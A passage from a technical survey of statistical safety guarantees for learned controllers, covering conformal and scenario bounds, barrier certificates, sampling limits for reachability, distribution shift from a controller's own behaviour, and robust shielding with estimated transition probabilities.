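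This difference comes from the guarantees. The target for the conformal set was 95% coverage on average, while the target for the scenario set was at least 95% coverage, with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of falling short. A conformal set that left out only six samples would have been identical to the scenario set. With 72,347 samples, the two sets were nearly the same because coverage hardly varies between calibration sets that large.

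Dietrich and colleagues recommend a held-out test for an existing prediction set and the scenario approach for learning a set and its guarantee together. They consider conformal prediction most useful for improving a poor prediction set.

### Choosing α after counting violations

The formulas are so similar that an engineer can mistakenly switch between them halfway. Suppose the square is narrow and the robot has room for a radius of exactly 1 metre. The engineer finds that k of the 99 calibration scores exceed 1 metre. In conformal prediction, a radius exceeded by k scores corresponds to α = (k+1)/100, so the engineer reports coverage of 1−α.

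If no scores were above 1 metre, the engineer would report 99% coverage. But the radius was fixed at 1 metre, so its true coverage does not depend on the recordings. If the true coverage is 97%, about 5% of calibration sets will contain no score above 1 metre, and the engineer will falsely report 99%. Another 15% of sets will contain exactly one such score, and the engineer will falsely report 98%.

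The rank argument does not apply here because it requires α to be fixed and the radius to depend on the data. For a fixed radius and no violations in 99 recordings, the valid bound is Clopper–Pearson, which gives a failure probability of at most 3.0% with 95% confidence.

One of the three 2024 papers that Coppola and Mazo criticise contains this error. O'Sullivan and colleagues find a matching error in the same paper's use of the scenario approach, because the number of samples to discard was set after all the samples had been seen.

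The error also arises when an engineer tries several ranks and keeps the one that gives a convenient radius. With 90 scores, the largest gives a bound of 5% with 99% confidence. To choose among five ranks after seeing the radii, the engineer must divide β equally among them, which raises the bound for the largest score to 6.7%.

The correction by Dietrich and colleagues that allows for every possible count also divides β by K+1. It gives a looser bound than the held-out test, but the gap shrinks as the data grow. With 15,000 samples and β of one in a billion, the average bound was 0.84% with the correction and 0.73% with the held-out test.

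## From sampled states to a guarantee for every state

A shield's proof covers every state in its model, including states that no test run has visited. When the states are continuous, samples alone can't support a claim about all of them. The engineer also has to know something in advance, such as the equations of motion or a limit on how abruptly the system's behaviour can change.

### Barrier certificates

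A barrier certificate is a function of the state whose value changes along runs in a way that shows the system never, or only rarely, becomes unsafe. It plays the same role as a shield's winning region, but the engineer doesn't have to divide the state space into bands.

Suppose a robot is x metres from the centreline, and its controller steers it back by a tenth of that distance at each step while a gust w pushes it up to half a metre either way. Its next position is 0.9x + w, and it fails if it gets 8 metres from the line. A robust barrier certificate is a function h that satisfies two inequalities for some fixed γ between 0 and 1:

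- h(x) ≤ 0 in every unsafe state.
- h(next state) ≥ γ · h(x) for every safe state and every possible gust.

Here h(x) = 5 − |x| works with γ = 0.9. In unsafe states h is at most −3. After one step the robot is at most 0.9|x| + 0.5 metres from the line, so the new value of h is at least 4.5 − 0.9|x|, which equals 0.9 · h(x). If h is positive now, it is therefore positive at every later step, so a robot that starts less than 5 metres from the line stays less than 5 metres from it.

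If the gusts have no useful upper limit, such a function may not exist. A stochastic barrier certificate is a function b that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and rises by at most λ per step on average. The probability of failure within k steps is then at most b(x) + kλ, where x is the starting state. If the gusts average zero with a standard deviation of half a metre, b(x) = x²/64 works with λ = 0.25/64, or about 0.0039. A robot that starts on the centreline therefore has at most a 3.9% chance of failing within ten steps.

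Samari and colleagues point out that failing to find a barrier certificate does not show whether the system is safe. The engineer may have searched the wrong family of functions.

### One state, most states, a whole run

In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) consider an engineer who knows the equations of motion but has only a sample of gusts. They take h to be a polynomial with m unknown coefficients and require the second inequality to hold for every state under each sampled gust. A solver proves this algebraically for all states by writing a polynomial as a sum of squares, which can't be negative, so only the gusts need a statistical argument.

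Wu and colleagues' first theorem gives a pointwise guarantee. For any one state, with confidence 1−β, the inequality holds at the next step with probability at least 1−ε. They state that this doesn't extend to several steps. That is because the confidence applies to a state chosen before the engineer sees the data, whereas the states a run reaches depend on the gusts.

Suppose a system passes through each of 100 states once per run, and every possible data set gives a certificate that is wrong about exactly one state, with each state equally likely to be that one. For any state chosen in advance, the certificate is right with 99% confidence. It is also always right about 99% of the states. But every run passes through the state it is wrong about, so it never justifies the claim that a whole run is safe. A union bound would solve this for 100 states, but not for infinitely many.

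The second theorem solves the problem by treating each sampled gust as one constraint, which requires the inequality to hold from every state. For a given gust and state, the inequality is linear in the coefficients of h, so the coefficients that satisfy it for all states form a convex set. The scenario bound then limits the probability that a new gust violates the constraint to ε. A gust that satisfies the constraint is harmless from every state where h is positive, so a run that starts in such a state stays safe for k steps if all k gusts satisfy it. If the gusts are independent, this happens with probability at least (1−ε)ᵏ.

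The stronger claim also needs fewer samples. For a polynomial of degree four in two variables, which has 15 coefficients, the second theorem's sample-size formula gives 4,382 gusts at ε = 1% and 99.9% confidence. The formula for the pointwise theorem, which relies on VC dimension, gives about 66,000. This reduction comes from convexity, so it doesn't apply to neural networks.

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues compared this method with a worst-case calculation that allows for every possible gust. The table shows how much of the safe set each certificate covered, and what it guarantees for a run that starts in the part it covered.

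| Certificate | Share of safe set covered | Probability of staying safe for five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 45% | 100% |
| Sampled, ε = 1% | 65% | at least 95% |
| Sampled, ε = 10% | 69% | at least 59% |
| Sampled, ε = 50% | 86% | at least 3% |

All the sampled guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence. The worst-case method covers less because it allows for gusts of 0.6, although the gusts in this experiment had a standard deviation of only 0.09. But the sampled method took nearly eight minutes for ε = 1%, compared with four seconds for the worst-case method.

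Sampling did not help with a model of a jet engine, where extreme disturbances were as common as mild ones. Even a few dozen samples would come close to the worst case, and the method found no safe region for any ε up to 99%. A stochastic barrier certificate did give a guarantee, but only a pointwise one for one step. Averaged over the safe set, its lower bound on the probability of staying safe was 52%, one percentage point less than with a known distribution because of the margin added for sampling error. With this experiment's settings, the theorem's formula requires more than 100 million sampled disturbances.

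Wu and colleagues also question a step in three earlier papers on stochastic barrier certificates. Chebyshev's inequality holds for a function fixed in advance, but those papers apply it to a function chosen using the data. Without a further argument, this is the same mistake as picking the best of 100 networks and certifying it with the same runs used to pick it.

### Certificates fitted to whole runs

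Rickard and colleagues train a neural network as the barrier certificate h without needing the equations of motion. Each of their samples is a complete run from a random starting state. Their inequality covers a fixed horizon of T steps and allows h to fall at each step by less than 1/T of the gap between its lowest value in any starting state and its highest value in any unsafe state. If the robot in the centreline example starts within 1 metre of the line, h = 5 − |x| is at least 4 at the start and at most −3 in unsafe states, a gap of 7. Since h falls by at most 0.5 per step, and 0.5 is less than 7/T for T up to 13, h certifies 13 steps.

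The result is a PAC guarantee that a new run will meet the certificate's conditions. It covers the whole run, so there is no need to multiply probabilities over its steps. However, the probability is still averaged over starting states.

An engineer could also compute a bound without the certificate by counting how many of the same runs fail. Rickard and colleagues report the bounds from both methods, each based on 1,000 runs and holding with 99.999% confidence.

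| System | Bound from the certificate | Bound from counting failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two variables, always safe | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Eight variables, always safe | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Two variables, sometimes unsafe | 38.7% | 3.8% |

The third system's actual failure rate was about 1.3%. Computing its certificate took nine hours, while the count took about four seconds. For someone who needs only a failure probability, counting is clearly better. The certificate also shows which regions separate safe runs from danger, and Rickard and colleagues hope to use it to design controllers. The certificate's conditions on the starting and unsafe states were checked only on a dense grid of points, so a strict proof would also have to cover the points in between.

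Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, fit two barrier certificates, one stricter than the other, to runs of a learned policy. They then train the policy further on situations that only the more lenient certificate accepts. For their guarantee, they assume that runs sampled in training represent those in deployment. They call this assumption trivial, although their introduction lists differences between training and deployment among the main obstacles to safety.

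### Filling the gaps between samples

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If the engineer knows this constant for the dynamics, they can use measurements at a finite number of states to prove a claim about every state.

Suppose the robot on the centreline drives on a day without wind. The engineer doesn't know the factor of 0.9, but she knows that moving the robot's starting point by 1 metre changes its next position by at most 1 metre. To show that h(next state) − 0.9 · h(x) is never negative, she starts the robot at half-metre intervals from −8 to 8 metres and measures its next position each time. The expression equals 0.5 at all 33 points. It can change by at most 1.9 per metre, and every state is within 0.25 metres of a measured one, so the expression is at least 0.5 − 0.475 = 0.025 for every state. This result has no ε or β.

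The number of grid points grows quickly with the number of state variables. A grid with 33 values for each of six variables has 1.3 billion points. It would have to be even finer, because the centre of a six-dimensional cell is further from its corners than in a cell of the same width with fewer dimensions.

If the engineer samples states at random instead of using a grid, the claim holds with confidence 1−β, since the samples might leave a large gap. Rickard and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind on a model of an electric motor with two state variables. It needed 257,149 samples to conclude with 99% confidence that the motor is always safe. Their own method used 1,000 runs to show, with the same confidence, the much weaker claim that at most 1% of runs are unsafe. On a system with four variables, however, even 10¹⁹ samples would have given the earlier method a guaranteed confidence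 of only 10⁻³⁰, while their method used 1,000 runs to show with 99.999% confidence that at most 2% of runs are unsafe.

Gaps in time need the same treatment, because a system that is safe at every recorded instant may briefly enter an unsafe state between two of them. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) closes these gaps by making the barrier inequality stricter. The extra margin depends on Lipschitz constants and speed bounds for the system and the certificate. It is also proportional to the longest interval between recordings, so recording twice as often halves it.

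All these arguments need a true upper limit on the rate of change. If the engineer estimates this constant from data, the largest slope she measures may be lower than the true maximum. A strip of ice 10 centimetres wide could lie between two of her half-metre marks and throw the robot off the taxiway. She would still measure a slope of 0.9 everywhere, and the calculation would certify the strip as safe. The argument needs the constant because samples alone can't rule out such changes between them. With an estimated constant, she can therefore conclude only that every state is safe if the estimate is high enough. Rickard and colleagues had to use estimated constants when they applied the earlier method to the four-variable system.

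Structural knowledge can greatly reduce the number of measurements needed. Samari and colleagues list monotonicity as one example. If the engineer knows that a robot starting further to the right always ends up further to the right, two measurements are enough to bound where every robot starting between them ends up. If a robot at 5 metres moves to 4.5 and one at −5 moves to −4.5, every robot that starts between them ends between −4.5 and 4.5.

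### Missing little probability but a whole region

The reachable set contains every state the system can be in at a given time. Suppose one starting state in 10,000 sends a robot into a ditch 50 metres from where all the others end up. An estimate that leaves out the ditch still covers 99.99% of the probability, so it can satisfy a conformal or scenario guarantee even though it is off by 50 metres as an estimate of the reachable set.

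Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, ask how many samples it takes to get the map right. They call an estimate accurate to within r if every reachable state lies within r of the estimate, and every point of the estimate lies within r of a reachable state. The system has n state variables and a Lipschitz constant L, and it runs for a time T. R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the set of starting states. They prove that if

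N < (e^(LT) · R/r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2β)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹,

then every method of estimating the reachable set from N independent samples will, for at least one system in the class they study, miss the accuracy r with probability greater than β.

For six variables, with LT = 1, R/r = 10 and β = 0.01, the right-hand side is

403.4 × 10⁶ × 3.912 / 128 ≈ 12.3 million.

With two variables, the number would be only 361. For the six-variable system, doubling the time horizon raises the number to about 5 billion, and halving r instead raises it to about 790 million.

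The proof uses two almost identical systems. In each, the starting states fill a ball except for a small hole, which is in a different place in each system. The dynamics stretch everything by a factor of e^(LT), so the hole's radius grows to slightly more than 2r. Samples can distinguish the two systems only if a sample from one lands where the other has its hole. In the six-variable example, each sample has about a one in 6.3 million chance of doing so.

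For safety, missing a reachable state is worse than including an unreachable one. An estimate that fills in both holes would count as inaccurate for both systems, but it would never miss a reachable state. It may raise false alarms by reporting that the system can reach an unsafe region when it can't. The limit of 12.3 million samples therefore applies to accurate maps, and a cautious estimate might need fewer.

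The limit applies even though the class contains only well-behaved systems. Liu and colleagues assume that:

- the dynamics have a known limit L on their rate of change;
- the set of starting states has no thin spikes or cusps, which they express as a minimum thickness r₀;
- the samples are independent, and their density never falls below a fixed fraction of the uniform density anywhere in that set.

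The six-variable calculation also requires r₀ to be between about 0.83r and 2.5r. Without conditions of this kind, a reachable region could have arbitrarily little probability, and no fixed number of samples would be sure to include a point from it. One test used a million starting states drawn from a disc in three different ways. With uniform sampling, the error of one estimator was 0.007. When the density fell towards zero at the edge of the disc, the error was 0.06 or 0.18, depending on how quickly the density fell.

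Under these assumptions, Liu and colleagues also prove that a finite number of samples is enough to put every reachable state within r of a sample. In the six-variable example with uniform sampling, their formula gives 61 trillion samples. The two bounds grow with the horizon and the required accuracy in nearly the same way, but they differ by a factor of about 5 million in this example, so neither is much use for planning a test campaign.

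The lower bound describes the worst system in the class, and many systems are easier. For example, when the robot steers back towards the centreline, neighbouring runs move closer together, so a longer horizon doesn't widen the gaps between samples. The theory also assumes fixed dynamics, so it can cover the states reached under one particular controller, but not all the states that any controller could reach. A shield's proof has to cover something closer to the larger set.

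The lower bound also does not apply to methods that choose each new sample based on earlier ones. Liu and colleagues tried this on simulated robot arms, aiming new samples at states far from those already found. Based on their fitted curves, halving the error with uniform sampling takes about 12 times as many samples for an arm with four state variables and 65 times as many for one with eight. With targeted sampling, the factors are about 7 and 23.

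## When deployment data differ from calibration data

A bound computed from samples can fail under distribution shift, when the deployment data come from a different distribution than the samples.

Deployment data can differ from calibration data because the environment changes, whether or not the robot is running. For example, an engineer who records pedestrians in June has no data on the icy pavements of January. In other cases the certified controller causes the shift, because it takes the machine into states missing from the recordings or because people react to it. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this second kind of shift "endogenous".

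Testing a finished controller avoids controller-induced shift because every test run already includes the controller's effects. The shift arises when designers use the calibration data to help set the controller, for example to choose the distance a planner keeps from pedestrians.

### How a plan invalidates its own data

Suppose a self-driving car starts with a cautious safety radius of 2 metres around each pedestrian's predicted position. An engineer records many crossings and finds that 95% of pedestrians stay within 1 metre of the prediction, so she reduces the radius to 1 metre. The car now passes closer and faster, so more pedestrians jump back or hurry, and covering 95% of them takes a radius of 1.3 metres. The 1-metre radius is now too small because it was calibrated on how pedestrians reacted to the more cautious car.

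She can recalibrate with new recordings, but that changes the plan again. Suppose that when the car uses a radius of r metres, it needs a radius of 1.6 − 0.3r metres to cover 95% of pedestrians. If we ignore sampling error, starting at 2 metres and recalibrating repeatedly gives radii of 1, 1.3, 1.21 and 1.24 metres. The radii of 1 and 1.21 metres are both too small to cover 95% of pedestrians when the car uses them. The sequence approaches 1.23 metres, where the radius in use equals the radius required.

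### Weighting the old recordings

Weighted conformal prediction keeps the old recordings but weights each one by a likelihood ratio, the new probability of its kind of scene divided by the old one. For the robot on the square, the radius covered 99% of trajectories in daylight but only 59% at dusk, when 10% of crossings took place. If half of all crossings are at dusk in winter, coverage falls from 95% to 79%. The engineer can correct for this by giving each daylight recording a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each dusk recording a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5.

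The new radius is the smallest one that leaves at most 5% of the total weight above it. The total includes the weight of the new scene, whose error is treated as infinite. With 90 daylight and 10 dusk recordings, a new dusk scene carries 4.8% of the total weight, so the radius has to be the largest of the 100 scores. With only eight dusk recordings out of 100, the radius would be infinite.

This correction assumes that the ratios are right and that people at dusk behave the same in winter as in the recordings. It can't account for scenes that never appear in the recordings.

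Weighting can also correct for a change of controller. If the old and new controllers both choose actions at random with known probabilities, the pedestrian's unknown reactions cancel out of the ratio, leaving only the controllers' own probabilities. But the ratios for each step multiply over a run. If the old controller chose an action 50% of the time and the new one chooses it 90% of the time, the ratio is 1.8 for one step and about 45 million for 30 such steps. A few recordings then receive almost all the weight. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says these methods have seen little practical use because such quantities are difficult to evaluate, especially in high-dimensional spaces. For a controller that never randomises, the ratio is usually zero or infinite.

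*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) uses weighting to bound the errors of a learned model of a machine's motion in regions with little training data. Its planner leaves enough room for those errors. On a car with four state variables and a quadcopter with twelve, the planner was safer than one with a single fixed error bound.

### Covering every nearby distribution

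Robust conformal prediction requires only a limit, r, on how far the distribution of prediction errors may shift. The engineer chooses a way to measure the distance between two distributions, then widens the radius until it reaches the target coverage for every distribution within r of the calibration distribution. The increase depends on the distance measure. If the probability of any event may change by up to 3 percentage points, she has to calibrate for 98% coverage to be sure of 95%. If she can pair every new error with a calibration error that differs by at most 0.2 metres, she adds 0.2 metres to the radius.

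A large shift may require a radius r too large to be useful. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, reduce the radius needed by generating data that resemble the new environment. They assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, describes how the environment has changed. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples, learns how the prediction errors depend on this quantity. In deployment, the car measures the quantity and calibrates on synthetic errors generated for the measured value. The radius r then has to cover only the gap between synthetic and real errors.

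The test used a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents and a coverage target of 90%. The ten test environments differed in how the other agents moved sideways, and the diffusion model was trained on five of them. When the car planned its whole path at the start, calibrating once on the original environment led to frequent safety violations, and using synthetic data without the extra margin led to some. With the margin, coverage met the target and safety was nearly perfect in all ten environments. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage was poor, so a low collision count does not show that the prediction sets are valid.

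The engineer still has to find r, which Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge requires prior knowledge. They estimate it from runs in the new environment or, if there are none, from runs in the most similar environments. Their distance measure depends on rare large errors, which a small sample can easily miss. An engineer who has runs from the new environment may not need r, because nine runs are enough for a finite conformal radius at 90% coverage. The method is more useful when conditions change too often to collect new runs each time, but r then depends on the assumption that the new environment resembles the ones used to estimate it. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by the car's own behaviour to future work.

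### Recalibrating until the radius settles

Binny and Dixit address those shifts by repeating the calibration until the radius stops changing. They prove that the radius will settle if a small change in it always leads to a smaller change in the required radius. At the crossing, the second change is 0.3 times the first. If pedestrians reacted four times as strongly, so that the required radius was 3.4 − 1.2r, the successive radii would be 2, 1, 2.2 and 0.76 metres, and the swings would keep growing. Binny and Dixit damp such swings by mixing each new radius with the previous one. An equal mix would give 2, 1.5 and 1.55 metres, close to the settled value.

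In the simulations, vehicles crossed a circle while avoiding each other. Only one vehicle used a calibrated margin in the two-vehicle simulations, but all three did in the three-vehicle simulations. Each method received 1,000 calibration recordings, either all at once or in four rounds of 250.

| Vehicles and method | Predictions that missed (target) | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
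| Two, calibrated once | 0.3% (15%) | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two, recalibrated | 12.4% (15%) | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Three, calibrated once | 40.4% (10%) | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three, recalibrated | 11.0% (10%) | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three, recalibrated with a retrained predictor | 7.1% (10%) | 0% | 97.0% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles, where it sometimes led to deadlock, and far too lax with three, so an engineer can't assume that ignoring the shift will only make the system too cautious. Recalibration came much closer to the target, although the 11.0% is slightly above it. These percentages are for individual predictions, whereas the guarantee requires the predictions for a given look-ahead time to be good enough throughout a run, which is harder to achieve.

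The guarantee also applies only once the radius has settled. With three vehicles and no retraining, the regions began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued past the fourth round. The procedure also starts with no margin, and 43% of the two-vehicle runs under that policy ended in a collision, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a street.

### Changing the policy in small steps

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) aim to keep every policy in a sequence of updates safe. In their proof, they compare how the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, would move when meeting the car under the old policy and under the new one. If the change of policy moves the pedestrian by at most M metres, anyone who stayed within q metres of the prediction under the old policy stays within q + M metres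 of it under the new one. The engineer can therefore calibrate q under the old policy and add M to it before deploying the new one.

M itself depends on the new radius, because a bigger change in the radius changes the plan more. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues bound it by κ times the change in the radius. The factor κ is the product of two sensitivities: how far a pedestrian moves when the car's controls change by one unit, and how much the controls change when the radius changes by one metre. If r is the old radius, the new radius r′ must satisfy

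r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

When q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

Suppose the engineer at the crossing knows that κ is at most 0.5. She starts with a radius of 2 metres and measures a q of 1 metre, so her next radius is (1 + 1)/1.5, or 1.33 metres. The new policy requires 1.2 metres. The radius after that is 1.24 metres, and later radii approach 1.23 metres from above without ever being too small. If she wrongly believed that κ was 0.1, her first update would give a radius of 1.09 metres, which is 18 centimetres less than the resulting policy requires.

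The method needs a starting radius that is already safe and a true upper limit on κ. That limit must hold for practically every pedestrian, because the average reaction is a poor guide to how someone who panics will move. The method also assumes that pedestrians do not make abrupt decisions. Someone waiting at the kerb may step out because the car is slightly slower than before, and their path then changes by metres. A κ large enough to allow for this would probably be useless, and the formula for enlarging the radius works only if κ is below 1.

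In Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' experiment, a simulated pedestrian moved away from the car at up to 1 metre per second, but the predictor did not model the car's effect on the pedestrian. Each update used 1,000 runs of half a second. The radius settled after a few updates, and coverage held throughout. However, κ was sometimes above 1, so they estimated it by making small changes to the policy in simulation and treated it as a tuning parameter. They acknowledge that this departs from their theory. The experiment is therefore evidence for the update rule, but it doesn't test the theorem under the conditions the theorem requires. They added a quadcopter study in the version published in June 2026.

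The confidence level also applies to each update separately. At 95% per update, the chance that the radii from 20 updates are all valid could be as low as 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

### When a safety margin causes the crash

Controller-induced shift can occur even when no other people are involved. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to machines whose equations of motion are only approximately known. The controllers use control barrier functions, which limit how fast the machine may approach danger, or control Lyapunov functions, whose values must keep falling until the machine comes to rest at a target. Both types of controller include a margin for model error, calculated from recorded runs using conformal prediction.

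One of their examples shows how this can go wrong. A cart starts up to 1 metre from a wall. In the model, its speed away from the wall equals the command u. Its real speed away from the wall is −(1 + x)u, where x is the distance to the wall, so a positive command drives it into the wall. The recorded runs all used u = −0.3, which moved the cart away from the wall, and every run was safe. In 90% of them, the model's error stayed below 1.34 metres per second.

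The engineer builds a controller with a margin of 1.34. To satisfy the model's safety condition, it must command at least 1.34 − 0.5x, which is at least 0.84 within a metre of the wall. Every cart therefore hits the wall within about 1.2 seconds. The model's error is always more than twice the command, so in every run it is at least 1.68 from the start, which exceeds the margin. The old data contained only gentle commands, but the margin made the controller issue stronger ones.

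The remedy is again to limit each change in the margin and allow for its effect. In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles and a coverage target of 90%, a margin calibrated once covered the model error in 66.8% of runs. Recalibrating without an allowance for the next change raised this to 87.2%, and the new method, which includes the allowance, raised it to 99.8%. None of the three methods caused a collision, so they differed in coverage but not in safety in this test. Calibrating once worked well in a separate pendulum test.

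The limit on sensitivity is even harder to obtain over long runs. The theoretical limit grows exponentially with the length of the run because small differences between paths can keep growing. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivity from data instead, with a separate allowance for the chance that the estimate is too low. That allowance, like the Lipschitz constants used to fill gaps between samples, is valid only under assumptions about how abruptly the system can change.

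Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the same idea to teams of robots. Errors within a team are closely related, so each mission contributes only one score per type of robot. A mission may count as a success even if, say, one of five robots exceeds its error bound. If no new margin within the permitted range satisfies the sensitivity condition, the team returns to a conservative starting margin, which the engineer must already know to be safe.

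### Steering the average error rate

Adaptive conformal inference requires no limit on the shift. It adjusts the radius after every prediction, using an error level that starts at the target α. With a step size of γ, each prediction changes the level as follows:

new level = old level + γ(α − e),

where e is 1 if the prediction missed and 0 otherwise. A lower level means a larger radius. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

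When the level is zero or lower, the method uses the largest possible error as its radius and cannot miss, so the level never falls below −0.045. Because the level starts at 0.1 and has this floor, the method misses at most 0.1T + 2.9 times in the first T predictions, which allows 12 misses in 100 predictions and 1,002 in 10,000. This bound holds for any sequence of data, even if the environment changes in the worst possible way.

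However, the limit applies to a count of past misses and does not bound the probability of failure in the next run. With 30 predictions per run, a 10% average could mean three misses in every run, or 30 misses in one run out of ten and none in the others. If errors stay unusually small for a long time, the level can climb towards 1 while the radius shrinks. If conditions then worsen, more than 20 misses in a row are possible.

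Another weakness of the standard rule is that it lowers the level by the same amount after a near miss as after a disaster. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) replaces e with e(1 + βc), where c measures the severity of a safety violation on a scale from 0 to 1 and β sets how much severity counts (β is not a confidence parameter here). With β = 10, a miss that causes a violation of severity 0.5 lowers the level by 0.295, which takes 59 successes to undo. In the long run, violations occur in at most a fraction α of steps, and the average severity per step is at most α/β.

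The new rule was tested on four control problems in which better task performance pushed the system towards violations. In one of them, a simulated car on a hill, the target was 10%. Violations occurred in 5.98% of steps under the standard rule and 1.53% under the new one, which also reduced average severity by about four fifths but made task performance slightly worse.

The proof assumes that the controller can always find an action that respects the current margin, even when the margin is largest. Wu, Ong and colleagues suggest emergency braking or hovering as a fallback. An engineer would have to certify that fallback separately, as with a shield that can get stuck. The long-run guarantee is useful when violations are minor and the machine can recover from them. If the first collision puts the machine permanently out of service, there will be no later successes to bring the average down.

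### What an engineer can check before deployment

Each repair replaces the assumption of unchanged data with a different one.

| Repair | What the engineer must know | Can she check it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | The likelihood ratio | Yes, if only the controller changes and both versions randomise with known probabilities. Otherwise she has to estimate it. |
| Robust sets | The size of the shift, r | Only roughly, and only for environments she can sample |
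| Recalibration | That the radius has settled | Yes, by testing the final policy |
| Small policy steps | The sensitivity κ and a safe starting radius | In a simulator, if its people react realistically |
| Adaptive inference | The largest possible error and a safe fallback | Partly, with a model of the machine |

The parameters r and κ make the unknown part of the argument explicit, so a reviewer can ask what would happen if they were twice as large. But a formula valid for every r up to 0.2 metres is not evidence that the shift will be that small. A certificate that uses either parameter should state its value and where it came from.

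A simpler check for controller-induced shift is to freeze the policy and test it on fresh runs with people who react to it. If no run fails, the zero-failure rule gives a bound that depends on neither r nor κ. The small-step method is still valuable if those runs take place on a real street, because it offers some assurance about the policy before anyone encounters it. The fresh test reflects only people's reactions at the time, which may change as they get used to the car.

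Tests run in June cannot show how pedestrians will behave on ice. An engineer can instead limit the certificate to conditions the car can measure, such as temperature, light and traffic density, and program the car to slow down or stop outside them. The engineer then has to show that the sensors detect the change in time and that stopping is safe. Changes that no sensor measures, such as a rise in electric scooter use, will show up only in new recordings.

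## Building a shield on estimated dynamics or estimated perception

A shield's proof assumes that the transition probabilities and the current state are known, but engineers often have to estimate them from data. A hybrid certificate combines a statistical bound for the estimated part with a proof for the rest. Engineers use the data to construct a set of models that contains the true one with confidence 1−β, then prove that every shielded policy is safe enough in all of those models.

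### An interval for every transition

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield for an MDP whose transition probabilities nobody knows. They need a simulator that can start in any state. The procedure is:

1. Try every action N times in every state and count where it leads.
2. Turn each count into a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of that transition.
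3. Divide the allowed error β among all the intervals, so that they are all correct together with confidence 1−β.
4. Compute the risk of failure for the worst probabilities that the intervals allow.
5. Build the shield from these worst-case risks.

An MDP with intervals in place of exact probabilities is a robust MDP. Step 4 treats it as a game between the controller, which picks actions, and an imaginary opponent, who picks probabilities within the intervals. The opponent's best strategy is to give every next state its lowest permitted probability and then assign the remainder to the most dangerous states, up to their upper limits. The worst-case risk of a safe state s is

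risk(s) = minₐ max_P Σ P(s′) · risk(s′),

where a is the controller's action, P is the opponent's choice, and every unsafe state has a risk of 1. The safety proof also works with any upper bound on these risks. This matters because value iteration can understate a risk if it stops too early.

Suppose an engineer tries each of the taxiing robot's three commands 10,000 times in each of its 15 states. Each time, the robot obeys in 9,000 trials and makes each of the two possible errors in 500. There are three outcomes per command, so she needs 135 intervals. With β = 5%, the robot's obedience rate could be as low as 88.9% and the rate of each error as high as 5.82%. If the shield permits only "straight" or the correcting turn, the probability of failing within two steps is at most

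11.1% × 5.82% = 0.65%.

The earlier figure of 0.5% relied on a value of 0.9 that was entered into the model by hand. The new figure holds with 95% confidence and comes from the robot's behaviour in the simulator.

### Transitions that never appear in the data

The calculation for the taxiing robot used the fact that a command has only three outcomes. Without such knowledge, any state might follow any other. A model with 100 states and 4 actions then needs 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 intervals. With β = 0.05, each interval may be wrong with probability 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, half of it at each end. If a transition never occurs in 10,000 samples, its probability could still be as high as

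1 − (6.25 × 10⁻⁷)^(1/10,000) = 0.14%.

The main problem is that no number of samples brings the limit to zero, so the opponent can always add a small chance of jumping straight to failure. Dividing β among so many intervals raises the limit, but a single interval with the whole error allowance would still leave it at 0.04%. At 0.14% per step, these jumps alone cause failure in 4.2% of runs of 30 steps and 76% of runs of 1,000 steps. If the specification has no fixed horizon, failure is certain in the worst case.

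Hamel-De le Court and colleagues close the gap with one of two assumptions. The first is that the engineer knows the graph of the MDP, meaning which transitions are possible. For instance, a robot that moves one cell at a time can't jump across a grid. Impossible transitions then have probability exactly zero, so only the possible ones need intervals.

Alternatively, the engineer may know that every transition that exists has a probability of at least p_min. If the lower limits for the observed transitions add up to more than 1 − p_min, too little probability is left for another transition. For example, if all 10,000 samples of an action in the 100-state model lead to the same state, the lower limit for that transition is 99.86%, and a p_min of 0.2% rules out any others.

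This rule is weaker for actions with several outcomes. If the samples split into 9,000, 500 and 500, the three lower limits add up to only 96.5%, so the rule can only exclude unseen transitions with a probability above 3.5%. In that case, comparing p_min directly with the 0.14% limit for each unseen transition is better.

Neither the graph nor the value of p_min comes from the data. Assuming the graph is known is the same as a classical shield relying on a list of possible next states, and a value of p_min is hard to justify for a physical machine. The stated confidence therefore covers sampling error but not the possibility that the graph omits a real transition, such as one caused by a patch of ice.

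### Spending a violation budget

The robust shield limits the risk of a whole run by giving the agent a violation budget, which starts at the failure probability p that the specification allows. With each action, the agent also declares a budget for every state that might come next. These budgets must meet two conditions:

- No state's budget may be lower than its worst-case risk.
- The average budget after the step, under the opponent's worst choice of probabilities, may not exceed the current budget.

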